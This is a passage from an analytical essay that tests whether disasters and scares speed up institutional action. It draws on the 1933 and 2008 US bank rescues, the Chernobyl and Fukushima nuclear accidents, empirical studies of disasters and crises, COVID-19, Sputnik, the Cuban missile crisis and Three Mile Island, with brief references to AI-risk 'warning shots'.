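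Without the IAEA this would surely have taken longer. The Soviet Union already belonged to it, Western states trusted its experts, and its staff could draft treaties. The drafters also built on its voluntary guidelines from 1984 and 1985, the latter on exchanging information after an accident. Chatham House writes that the disaster "forced" cooperation that Cold War tensions had blocked, but experts from both blocs had been working on these subjects before 1986. Until the disaster, governments had been unwilling to accept binding commitments.

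The conventions also required little. A state must report an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and states may ask one another for help. Neither convention makes any reactor safer or obliges anyone to close one, so almost no government stood to lose by signing. Binding rules on how to build and run nuclear plants were harder to agree on and took far longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996, ten years after the explosion. The response to Chernobyl passes the twelve-month test on notification but fails on reactor safety, even at 36 months. The shock was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Notification probably moved faster because the gap between winners and losers was much smaller. Fukushima in 2011, an accident with the same top severity rating, led only to a non-binding action plan.

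### Urgent goals and measurable ones

Under the second half of the claim, a shock works by producing a measurable goal. The duty to notify comes reasonably close to such a goal. After any accident, people can establish whether and when a government informed its neighbours, though they can dispute which releases count as significant under the convention. Governments agreed on that duty while drafting the convention, after the shock, and took much of it from earlier guidelines.

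The banking law of 1933 had a goal that people could partly measure. On 4 March, two days before the closure, outgoing Treasury Secretary Ogden Mills sent his successor an outline of three objectives: give people some money to trade with, reopen the banks, and reopen them soundly enough to prevent another collapse. Roosevelt reduced this to one sentence in his message to Congress: "Our first task is to reopen all sound banks." Anyone could count open banks, and Awalt told senators before the vote that he could open about 5,300 national banks with the law and about 2,600 without it.

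It was less clear which banks were "sound". Examiners visited most banks only twice a year, and Silber quotes the financial historian Barrie Wigmore's judgement that there were "no standards for judging which banks should reopen". When Awalt tried to tell Roosevelt that a few doubtful banks might slip through, the president cut him off. The huge Bank of America in California reopened only because the head of the San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank, who thought it should stay shut, gave way at two in the morning after eight hours of telephone calls.

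Silber argues that the reopened banks were safe because of a guarantee that the Act did not state. The Federal Reserve would lend them as much cash as depositors demanded, and on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover its losses. A bank with unlimited cash behind it can survive a run whether or not examiners classified it correctly. By the end of March the public had returned two thirds of the currency it had withdrawn. Peter Temin and Wigmore doubt that the bank holiday deserves much credit for the wider recovery, which they attribute to Roosevelt's later commitment to raising prices. Whether or not they are right, the narrower goal of ending the runs was visibly met within weeks. But more than 4,000 banks, with nearly $4 billion in deposits, were still closed in mid-April, and their depositors bore much of the cost of ending the runs.

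The 2008 law set no measurable objective. It authorised the Treasury to buy up to $700 billion of troubled assets from financial institutions, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning*. That figure limited spending but left open what the money should achieve. Bush spoke of preventing a crisis on Wall Street from becoming one in communities across the country, a goal nobody could measure. The members of Congress who switched their votes had agreed that something must happen now. If the goal was to calm the markets, it was not met that day, since the Dow closed 157 points down after the vote.

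The stated purpose did not last either. On 14 October, eleven days after enactment, the Treasury announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks by buying their shares. On 12 November Paulson dropped the plan to buy troubled mortgage assets, which he had asked Congress to fund. The objective was vague, and the Act defined a troubled asset broadly enough that the Treasury could make the change without going back to a House that had already voted no once. Greene, in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, notes that the share purchases resembled those the government had made under the 1933 Act. They may well have been the better policy. A precise target can speed up a programme, as the Covid-19 vaccine effort Operation Warp Speed suggests, but a precise remedy written into law that October could have tied the Treasury to the wrong policy.

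The 1933 Act had unplanned consequences too. Greene points out that it helped take the United States off the gold standard. But its immediate aim stayed the same, and Congress dealt with deposit insurance, which Roosevelt had opposed, in a separate law that June.

### What three successes can prove

These cases are famous because institutions moved fast after a disaster, so they can't show that the disaster was necessary, no matter how many there are.

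The order of events in the strongest cases supports the weak form of the claim. New York's bankers resisted a holiday until the gold ran low. Fifty-eight members of Congress changed their votes within four days of a market fall, and governments that had been content with voluntary guidelines accepted binding ones within months. It is hard to believe that all of this would have happened when it did without a shock. But in each case a text or an institution already existed when the shock came, and a similar problem remained unsolved afterwards. Thousands of American banks had failed earlier in the Depression, 2,290 of them in 1931, and no comparable law followed that year.

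One of the three cases, the 2008 bank rescue, also counts against the strong form of the claim, which holds that institutions act fast only when a shock has produced consensus and a measurable goal. The rescue followed a shock and became law in eighteen days without either consensus or a measurable goal. Defenders of the claim can drop the requirement of an agreed objective and say that fast action needs only a shock. That version is simpler and easier to test against cases where no disaster occurred.

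## How often does a shock lead to action?

Bank and reactor failures don't always lead to emergency laws. To learn how often shocks lead to action, researchers have to start from a list of disasters, including ones that few people outside the region remember, and check what governments did next. The largest studies of this kind cover natural hazards and economic crises, and most found a much weaker link between shocks and government action than the famous cases suggest.

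### Disasters and disaster policy

In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations plan for reducing losses from floods, earthquakes and other hazards. Countries then scored their own progress on 22 activities every two years, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement). *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used the scores to test whether disasters lead to reform. If they do, countries that had just had unusually bad years should have improved more than others.

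The data include 10,976 hazard events from 1970 to 2011, but the researchers used most of them only to establish what was normal for each country. The test covers disasters from 2007 to 2011 in 85 countries. For each country, they divided the number of events, the deaths, the people affected and the economic losses in those years by the country's long-term averages. They then subtracted the country's average policy score for 2007–11 from its average for 2011–15.

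About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but the correlations between how much they progressed and how badly they had suffered were very weak and slightly negative. They stayed that way when the researchers allowed for income, starting scores and the type of hazard. On some measures, such as preparedness, countries with unusually high economic losses did improve more than others, but this depended on which years the researchers used to define normal losses.

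Chile and Japan are both rich countries, and their losses were about five times and three times their 30-year averages, respectively. Chile reported the second-largest improvement, 0.85 points. Japan, where the 2011 earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, reported none. Swaziland reported the largest improvement, 1.55 points, although disasters had affected fewer people there than usual.

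These results are evidence against the view that disasters routinely produce better policy, but they are weaker evidence about fast action. The baseline overlaps with the years in which the disasters happened, so the study is most likely to miss the quickest responses. Suppose a country scored 2 before a flood in early 2008, passed a reform within months and scored 3 in every report from then on. Its average would be 3 in both periods, and the study would record no change.

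The researchers dropped countries that had no disasters, so all 85 countries in the study had at least one. They compared bad years with ordinary ones, and a five-year average does not distinguish one catastrophe from a run of moderate floods.

A large but rare effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose one in ten of the badly hit countries responded with an extra half-point improvement, which is large compared with the average gain of about 0.2. The group's average would rise by only 0.05. Changes in score varied so much between countries, especially outside the rich ones, that chance could easily produce a gap of 0.1 between two halves of the sample. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect after most disasters, but poor evidence against one after only a few.

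Another weakness is that officials graded their own countries without outside checks, although Nohrstedt and colleagues point out that the framework offered no rewards or penalties, so there was little reason to cheat. The scores may also miss some reforms, which could explain Japan's zero. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012 and introduced mandatory new reactor standards in July 2013, both within the study's second period. But the 22 activities concern disaster planning in general, so an overhaul of nuclear rules could leave the score unchanged.

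### Do cities respond differently?

Local politicians are closer to the people a disaster harms, so they might respond more. *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) matched 673 disasters between 2013 and 2018 with 3,604 measures that cities in 69 countries reported in 2018 and 2019. The measures ranged from flood defences to evacuation plans.

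Of the measures the cities took, 47 per cent dealt with a type of hazard that had recently struck the region. This doesn't show that the disasters prompted the measures, because a city that floods often will have flood defences whether or not the last flood changed anyone's mind. Cities with more disasters took more measures against the same hazard, but that relationship disappeared after controlling for city size, the time since the last disaster and national conditions such as political stability. Large cities in stable countries did more regardless of their experience of disasters.

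Neither the number of deaths nor the number of people affected made a general difference to what cities did. Economic losses mattered, but only in countries that were politically stable or chose officials on merit. In those countries, costlier disasters were associated with more measures against the same hazard and more general preparedness. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest that expensive disasters may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have fewer resources. This explanation fits the argument that a shock speeds up a law mainly when it hurts those who could block it. Nohrstedt and colleagues also suspect that wealth explains part of the pattern, because rich countries have more property to lose and more capable governments. Of the 229 cities in the most stable group, 227 were in high-income countries.

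Both studies found that disasters generally have little effect on policy, and the second identified a condition under which they have some. It also found that measures were more common after recent disasters than after older ones, as one would expect if policy windows close. However, the cities did not report when they adopted each measure, so some "responses" may have predated the disaster.

### Economic crises and reform

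Researchers have tested the claim that crises bring reform more often for economic crises than for floods, and the results vary with the kind of crisis. In *Do Crises Induce Reform*, Easterly and Drazen (2001) looked at inflation, the black-market premium (the gap between a currency's official price and its street price), the current account deficit, the budget deficit and falling output per head. Countries with extreme inflation or an extreme black-market premium later performed better than countries where the same problem had been moderately high. They found no similar pattern for the deficits or falling output.

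Part of the inflation result could be regression to the mean, since very high inflation tends to fall back anyway. That would explain a fall towards the moderate cases, but not why the extreme cases ended up doing better than them. Hyperinflation is also unusual because it quickly and visibly harms nearly everyone who holds money. It can't go on for long because people stop using the currency, whereas a budget deficit can last for decades. Easterly and Drazen think the pattern of foreign aid may help explain their results. In Alesina and Drazen's model, aid that cushions a government would let the opposing sides hold out longer.

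Their measure is later economic performance, so it does not show directly what governments did. Fidrmuc and Tichit measured reform more directly, using scores for progress on matters such as privatisation, price controls and banking in 29 post-communist countries from 1990 to 2008. Recessions there ranged from mild to catastrophic, with Georgia losing about three quarters of its output. Countries with deeper recessions reformed faster afterwards, and this effect did not fade with time.

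So falling output seems to have mattered in eastern Europe and central Asia when it did not in the wider sample. These countries were unusual because all had started from central planning and nearly all began to leave it at the same time. The transition also caused much of the recession. Fidrmuc and Tichit reduced this problem by relating reform in each year to conditions in the year before, but output and reform were still part of the same upheaval. The crises did not speed up every kind of change. Democratisation was slower where output fell further, except in the deepest collapses, and institutions such as the rule of law tended to get worse before they improved.

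Political crises may matter more for reform than economic ones. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises*, found this in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000, measuring reform by changes in labour-market and trade rules. The American banking deadlock of 1933 also ended with a change of president.

### Democracies and autocracies after a financial crisis

*Policies in Hard Times*, by Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021), treats cause and effect the most carefully of these studies. They identified 306 banking, inflation and debt crises and tracked reform in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006, scoring how open seven parts of each economy were to markets on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared changes in a country's scores in the five years from the start of a crisis with changes in countries that were not within five years of the start of one. For most of the seven measures,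 the countries' scores had been moving in parallel before the crisis, which makes it less likely that earlier reforms caused it.

Crises did not bring liberalisation. Across all countries, openness in banking fell by about 8 per cent of its average level, and openness to foreign capital by about 9 per cent. The democracies showed no statistically significant change on any measure. The decline came from the autocracies, whose scores for banking and foreign capital each fell by about 0.08 points.

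Gokmen and colleagues explain this by the pressures that rulers face after a crisis. They found that autocratic governments faced more protests and were more likely to fall, and they argue that autocrats protect favoured businesses from competition to stay in power. In democracies, crises brought both political instability and intervention by the International Monetary Fund. Voters and lenders then pressed for different things, and reform stalled. They also cite research showing that American lawmaking after financial crises was typically "limited and delayed", so the fast responses of 1933 and 2008 were probably exceptional.

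This is in some tension with the finding by Campos and colleagues, since political danger goes with reform in one study and with retreat in the other. Perhaps a crisis that removes a ruler allows change, while one that only frightens him makes him buy support. That is a guess, and the two studies also cover different reforms and periods.

Economists usually cite the result as evidence against the idea that crises cause reform. But the index counts new controls on foreign capital as a step backwards, and a government that imposes them within months of a currency collapse has acted fast, with a binding rule, even if many economists think the rule is a bad one. The fall in the banking score began in the year of the crisis and deepened over the next two years. So the study is strong evidence that financial crises do not reliably produce the reforms economists recommend, and it may also be modest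 evidence that they produce quick action of other kinds.

### Whether the action was fast

None of these researchers set out to measure how quickly governments acted. Most of their data could not show it.

| Study | Response measured | What the data show about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nohrstedt and colleagues, countries | Self-scored disaster policy | One four-year average compared with the one before |
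| Nohrstedt and colleagues, cities | Measures reported by cities | Year of reporting, but not of adoption |
| Easterly and Drazen | Later economic performance | Better or worse results after the episode |
| Fidrmuc and Tichit | Market reform scores | Change from one year to the next |
| Gokmen and colleagues | Openness to markets | Average over five years, and year-by-year estimates |

In the first study, a country that spent four years writing a good flood law could score higher than one that passed a poor law in six weeks. So none of the studies gives the share of shocks that lead to a binding rule or a funded programme within twelve months. They show how much policy changed on average, which could be close to zero even if a few shocks led to very fast laws.

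Wider reviews of the literature do not establish how often a shock leads to action. In *Do Crises Induce Reform*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) surveyed the economic evidence and concluded that nobody yet fully understands how crises are supposed to cause reform. In *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 428 articles from the past two decades and found that the meaning of "crisis" remains ambiguous. Because they searched for articles that mention a crisis, counting their cases would not show how often policy changes quickly without one.

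### Which disasters change laws

According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, he narrowed Kingdon's idea of a focusing event to try to separate the disasters that matter politically from those that don't. The event must also be fairly rare, its harm must be concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at practically the same time. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will hold.

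Many disasters bring a burst of bad press but little action. Those that lead to action tend to be sudden and severe, and it also matters how people explain them and which agencies are responsible. A single event is often not enough. Opportunities for policy change arise more often after repeated failures of the same kind, sometimes in neighbouring places. Deep disagreement can also stop attention from leading to action. School shootings in the United States get onto the agenda every time but seldom lead to new policy, because each side promotes its own account of the problem and tries to keep the other's off the agenda.

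The Exxon Valdez spill shows that a shock can help break a stalemate. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil. By then, Congress had been trying for about 14 years to pass a comprehensive law on oil spills. The main obstacle was whether federal law should override the states' own liability rules, which were often stricter. The House of Representatives and the oil and shipping industries wanted it to, but the Senate refused. While the two chambers disagreed, low federal limits on liability stayed in place, so delay cost the companies little.

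After the Exxon Valdez spill, it became much harder to defend a limit on what polluters owed. In June 1989 three more spills occurred within about a day, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston. The House dropped its provision overriding state liability laws, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 left states free to demand more than federal law did. The act also required new tankers to have double hulls. In the war of attrition model, the spills made delay harder to sustain for the side that had been comfortable with it, and that side conceded the dispute over state law that had held up the bill.

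President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months after the accident. So one of the best-known successes in this literature misses the twelve-month limit but falls within the 24-month one. Congress had worked on earlier bills for more than a decade and still needed a second session to finish.

DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after a disaster merely send more money to existing programmes, without anyone examining why those programmes failed. Such a law would count as fast action because it funds a programme, but it might do nothing about the next disaster.

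### Fukushima: the same rating, a weaker treaty

Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents to have reached level 7, the top of the international scale for nuclear events. Two binding conventions followed Chernobyl, but the action plan that the IAEA's member states endorsed after Fukushima, in September 2011, only asked them to review their reactors and emergency arrangements voluntarily. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require existing reactors, as well as new ones, to be able to limit a large release of radiation. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in February 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration of principles.

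Fukushima released much less radioactive material than Chernobyl, but the larger difference is probably in what governments still had to agree on. After Chernobyl, they had accepted a duty to warn their neighbours, which cost little. The remaining step, rebuilding old reactors, was expensive, and the countries that owned many of them would have paid most of the bill.

Individual countries could respond very quickly to the Fukushima accident. Germany's parliament voted on 30 June 2011 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022, and the law took effect in August, less than five months after the accident, which had harmed no Germans. But Germany had already legislated for a nuclear exit in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only the previous autumn, so the law largely restored an older plan. Japan, where the accident happened, took 18 months to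 set up its new regulator and more than two years to put the new standards into force. The same accident therefore counts as producing fast action, slow action or none, depending on the institution.

### COVID-19: a vast response and thin preparation

The size of a shock does not determine the response. Countries have reported more than seven million deaths from COVID-19, and the true number is certainly higher. Governments closed borders, paid workers to stay at home and funded vaccines within months, but they have prepared poorly for the next pandemic.

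DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not fit the definition of a focusing event well, because it was not sudden in the way an earthquake is, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. They counted mentions of COVID-19 and of earlier outbreaks such as Ebola and swine flu in the New York Times and in the record of debates in Congress from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a profound effect on what Congress and the press talked about, but as of early 2021 it had not led to robust lessons that governments could apply to similar hazards.

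The pandemic may have weakened the effect of other disasters. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after. Public attention was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The cause is uncertain because the sample is small and storms differ in how many people they threaten. If the result holds, the attention a disaster gets depends partly on what people have just lived through.

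International preparation moved slowly. A World Bank fund to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks opened in September 2022, more than two and a half years after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020. It began with pledges of about $1.4 billion, while the WHO and the World Bank had estimated the shortfall in international funding at about $10.5 billion a year. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing treaty on outbreaks, came into force in September 2025 and added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

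The most ambitious result is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 after negotiators missed a deadline a year earlier. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none against, and 11 abstained. The United States had left the talks. Once in force, the agreement will oblige its parties to strengthen disease surveillance and make national pandemic prevention plans, with wide discretion over how they do so. It explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

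The most concrete promise in the WHO pandemic agreement is that manufacturers joining a new scheme would give the WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. In return they would get access to samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. Rich and poor countries could not agree on the terms, so the World Health Assembly left them to an annex due in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly has adopted that annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it. Six years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, the agreement was not yet binding on any country.

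## Can an alarming event without deaths do the same work?

Institutions acted faster after three Cold War scares that killed almost no one than they did after COVID-19 to prepare for the next pandemic. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy told Americans that there were Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and for six days the two countries were close to nuclear war. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Sputnik hurt nobody, and enemy fire killed one American pilot over Cuba. The harm from the reactor was too small to measure, according to *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts. These events therefore test whether fast action requires deaths or losses.

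| Alarming event | Response | Date | Event-to-action time | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Research agency ARPA | 7 February 1958 | 4 months | Army, Navy and Air Force guarding their own programmes |
| Sputnik | Law creating the space agency NASA | 29 July 1958 | 10 months | A reluctant president and rival plans in Congress |
| Sputnik | National Defense Education Act | 2 September 1958 | 11 months | Resistance in the House of Representatives to federal money for schools |
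| Cuban missile crisis | Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | Little beyond low priority |
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial nuclear test ban in force | 10 October 1963 | 11½ months | A dispute over inspections |
| Three Mile Island | Industry inspection body INPO | December 1979 | 8 to 9 months | Each company answering only for its own plants |

All six responses came within twelve months, but they are not equally good cases. The test ban came only twelve days before that limit, and the hotline cost very little. INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, counts only as a funded programme, because the nuclear industry set it up itself and no law required companies to join.

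### Whom Sputnik frightened

*Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in a 2024 book on President Dwight Eisenhower, summarises the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that "elite voices" in politics and the news media created the Sputnik crisis while most people stayed calm. Many accounts say instead that Sputnik threw Americans into a panic.

The polls mostly support him. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at a Washington seminar a year after the launch, which is recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958). In one survey 13 per cent thought the country had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Baltimore only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of newspaper coverage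 barely changed that. Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". He thought officials had mistaken the amount of news coverage for the strength of public feeling.

The alarm also took time to grow. According to NASA, the furor built up over several days as opinion-makers considered what the launch meant for national security. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017) that concern took two months to develop fully. By then the Soviet Union had launched a dog in a much heavier satellite, and the first American attempt had exploded on the launch pad in front of the press.

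*The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears* draws on letters to the media in which some Americans showed anxiety and a good deal of confusion about what satellites could do, but people who write to newspapers are not typical. Eisenhower's approval rating had fallen from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent that November, but the drop may reflect the weak economy and the confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The pollster Claude Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not lowered Eisenhower's popularity any further. The public seems to have been interested and a little uneasy, and most of the urgency came from politicians and journalists.

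The people who raised the alarm over Sputnik had reasons to do so. Senator Stuart Symington quickly blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts for "growing Communist superiority" in missiles, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings in November. Both were leading candidates for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. Scientists and defence companies could expect more money. Some of these people also sincerely believed that the country was in danger, since a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead across an ocean.

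They were partly wrong. Soviet warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone, and Soviet guidance systems were poor. Eisenhower didn't know all of this, but photographs from secret U-2 flights had shown him that the Soviet Union was a few months ahead at most and had not prepared to deploy its missiles. He could not say so without exposing the flights. He eventually accepted about $2 billion of extra defence spending that he thought unnecessary.

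In late August 1957, about six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile. Many Americans dismissed the announcement as propaganda, even though this was the weapon that Sputnik later made them fear. The satellite was harmless, but its radio signal was easy to pick up from the ground, so nobody could deny that it was there. Undeniable evidence seems to have mattered more than the size of the threat in shaping the American reaction.

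### What Washington did with the alarm

Neil McElroy became defence secretary five days after the launch. On 20 November he told Congress that he wanted one agency to run satellite and missile defence research for the whole department. The armed services fought the plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to endorse it, and the Air Force secretary told McElroy that he lacked the legal power to give the agency its own contracts and laboratories. In December the Air Force set up a space directorate of its own, until McElroy forced it to retreat. But Eisenhower had resented the rivalry between the services for years, and he used his State of the Union address in January to demand that it stop. McElroy issued the order creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency on 7 February 1958, the date that DARPA's *ARPA is born* gives. (DARPA is the agency's present name.)

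ARPA had about half a billion dollars in its first full financial year, some of it for projects that the armed services had already begun. A House subcommittee had recommended something similar in 1954, urging the defence secretary to run a basic research programme from his office. As with the banking law of 1933, the event gave an existing idea the support it had lacked.

Eisenhower was much less keen on NASA. In early February he told Republican leaders that he would rather have "a good Redstone", an Army missile, "than hit the moon". By then Democratic senators had introduced bills to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or to a new department of science, so he risked losing control of the policy if he did nothing. His science adviser, James Killian, persuaded him to build a civilian agency out of an existing one that had studied flight since 1915. Eisenhower sent the proposal to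 Congress on 2 April. In July, to speed up the bill, he accepted an advisory council that Johnson wanted and he disliked. Both houses passed the final version unanimously.

Education had been stuck the longest. On the day Sputnik went up, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, sent a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill. According to a Senate history page quoted by the online archive STS Infrastructures, McClure pointed out that the Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the previous three Congresses and that all of them had died in the House. He suggested presenting the next one as a defence measure. Hill's House counterpart, Carl Elliott, was holding hearings away from Washington when he heard about the satellite. An aide told WHYY, in *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, that Elliott said, "This is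 our chance to do something." According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Hill and Elliott renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act.

The administration's earlier bills to build classrooms had run into amendments on desegregation. The education secretary, Marion Folsom, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to concentrate on mathematics and science, which avoided much of the fight over race. The main remaining dispute was about 10,000 federal scholarships a year, which the House replaced with loans. So Sputnik made it harder to vote no (a higher *c* in the war of attrition model), and the new design gave opponents less to object to (a lower *D*).

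None of this came with an agreed measure of success. In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Congress justified the spending by "the present emergency" and the need to develop the skills of the young, a goal that nobody could verify had been met. Politicians wanted to catch up with the Soviet Union but disagreed about whether the United States was behind. The target of landing a man on the Moon within the decade came only in 1961.

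The response was also much slower if we count from the first warnings. In 1946 Project RAND, a research group that advised the Air Force, predicted that the first satellite would "inflame the imagination of mankind" and make its owner look like the world's leader in science. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, called the satellite contest "a race that we cannot afford to lose". ARPA followed 33 months later.

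### Cuba and a treaty that was already drafted

The hotline was the most direct response to the Cuban crisis. During the crisis, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy through the American embassy in Moscow. By the end, Khrushchev was having his replies read out on Moscow radio to save time. Both governments had included faster communication in their disarmament proposals earlier in 1962, but neither had treated it as urgent. They signed an agreement to set up a direct link on 20 June 1963, and the link began working on 30 August.

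The test ban had a much longer history. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal negotiations in Geneva in October 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the Americans and British offered a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet government rejected it.

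Khrushchev accepted essentially the same bargain the following July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. The governments signed it on 5 August 1963. The idea and the solution to the inspection problem therefore already existed before the crisis, which seems to have made both leaders more willing to use them. On 28 October 1962, the day the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban, which is good evidence that he connected the ban with the crisis.

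The crisis did not settle the main dispute, which was over inspections. In the following months the Americans lowered their demand to seven a year and Khrushchev offered two or three, but they got no closer. They reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades. The treaty came nine months after the crisis, so other causes could have contributed. Parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which made an agreement with the West more attractive. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward, but nobody can say by how much.

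Unlike the laws of 1958, the test ban had a clear objective, which negotiators had settled on before the crisis. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and other countries could usually detect a violation from a distance. The Option Space, a newsletter that compares historical scares with AI, argues that later agreements built on the hotline and the test ban, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. This may be right, but those agreements came too late to count as a fast response to the crisis.

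### Three Mile Island: a frightened public and a quieter Congress

About 140,000 people left their homes after the accident at Three Mile Island. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier. If public fear were enough to make governments act, this should have been the strongest of the three cases.

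Three Mile Island had mixed results. After President Jimmy Carter's commission reported on the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and The Option Space calls these reforms major. But AI Impacts notes that safety rules were already getting stricter and that companies had already cancelled many planned reactors. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) contrasts the accident with the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long stalemate in Congress. Three Mile Island had "less concrete results" because its effects were intangible and people were already deeply divided over nuclear power. The spill killed seabirds, and that harm was hard to dispute. The meltdown didn't measurably hurt anyone, so people could see it as evidence that nuclear power was dangerous or that the safety systems had worked, depending on what they already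 believed.

The companies that ran reactors had less to argue about. One operator's mistakes had damaged confidence in all of them, and they could expect a second accident anywhere in the country to do more damage. Each therefore had a reason to pay someone to check how well the others ran their plants. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes operating standards, inspects plants and compares their performance. The companies see one another's results, so a badly run plant embarrasses its managers in front of their peers. After Chernobyl, the industry copied the model worldwide.

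After the accident, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and regulators in several foreign countries revised their training and emergency plans. But the radiation had not crossed a border, and the lack of a treaty did little harm to any government, so no treaty followed. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

Congress did not respond to Sputnik and Three Mile Island in proportion to public alarm. It passed two major laws within a year of Sputnik, though most Americans took the satellite calmly, and did less after the reactor accident, which many took very seriously. The alarm that mattered was among people who could act, namely senators and officials in 1958, two heads of government in 1963 and utility executives in 1979.

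### If a scare counts as a shock

These people also expected to suffer if they did nothing. Senators feared a rival power and how voters would judge them at the next election, Kennedy and Khrushchev feared each other's missiles, and the utilities feared the next accident. A scare can make waiting less attractive before any harm occurs, because people begin to count the losses they expect. They must also know enough to see the event as a sign of something worse, though they can misread it, as the missile fears of 1957 showed.

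Both conditions seem to be needed. When the Soviet Union announced its missile test in August 1957, Americans had the same rival to fear, but many did not believe the news. Foreign governments understood what had happened at Three Mile Island but faced little pressure to agree on a treaty. These comparisons are only suggestive, and we cannot tell from three famous scares how often a scare leads to action.

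If a shock has to involve mass deaths or a market collapse, the strong form of the claim is false. Sputnik is the clearest counterexample, because it did no harm yet led to a new agency and new laws despite real resistance. If a bad enough scare also counts as a shock, all three cases fit, but the claim becomes much harder to test because scares, unlike deaths and financial losses, have no natural unit. Press coverage is an uncertain measure. The New York Times gave Sputnik a three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short article on page three.

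Other definitions are looser still. AI Impacts uses "warning sign" for any event that increases concern about a type of existential risk, whether or not it does harm. That is fine for collecting examples, but it defines the event partly by the reaction to it, the same circularity Rodrik criticized in the literature on economic crises. The Option Space allows the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to count as an early warning shot.

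Scares are also common. Between 1953 and 1962 Americans lived through the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, the Suez crisis, Sputnik, the loss of a U-2 over Russia, the building of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. A historian could find a recent scare before a large share of that decade's defence programmes, including many that would have gone ahead anyway. When scares are this frequent, finding one before a programme is weak evidence that it caused the programme.

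The widened claim also means that people who want a law no longer have to wait for a disaster. They can have a bill ready and attach it to the next frightening event, as McClure did. They can also exaggerate a modest event, as some of Eisenhower's critics did, and get fast action against a danger that is smaller than it looks.

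## Has fast action ever come from a forecast alone?

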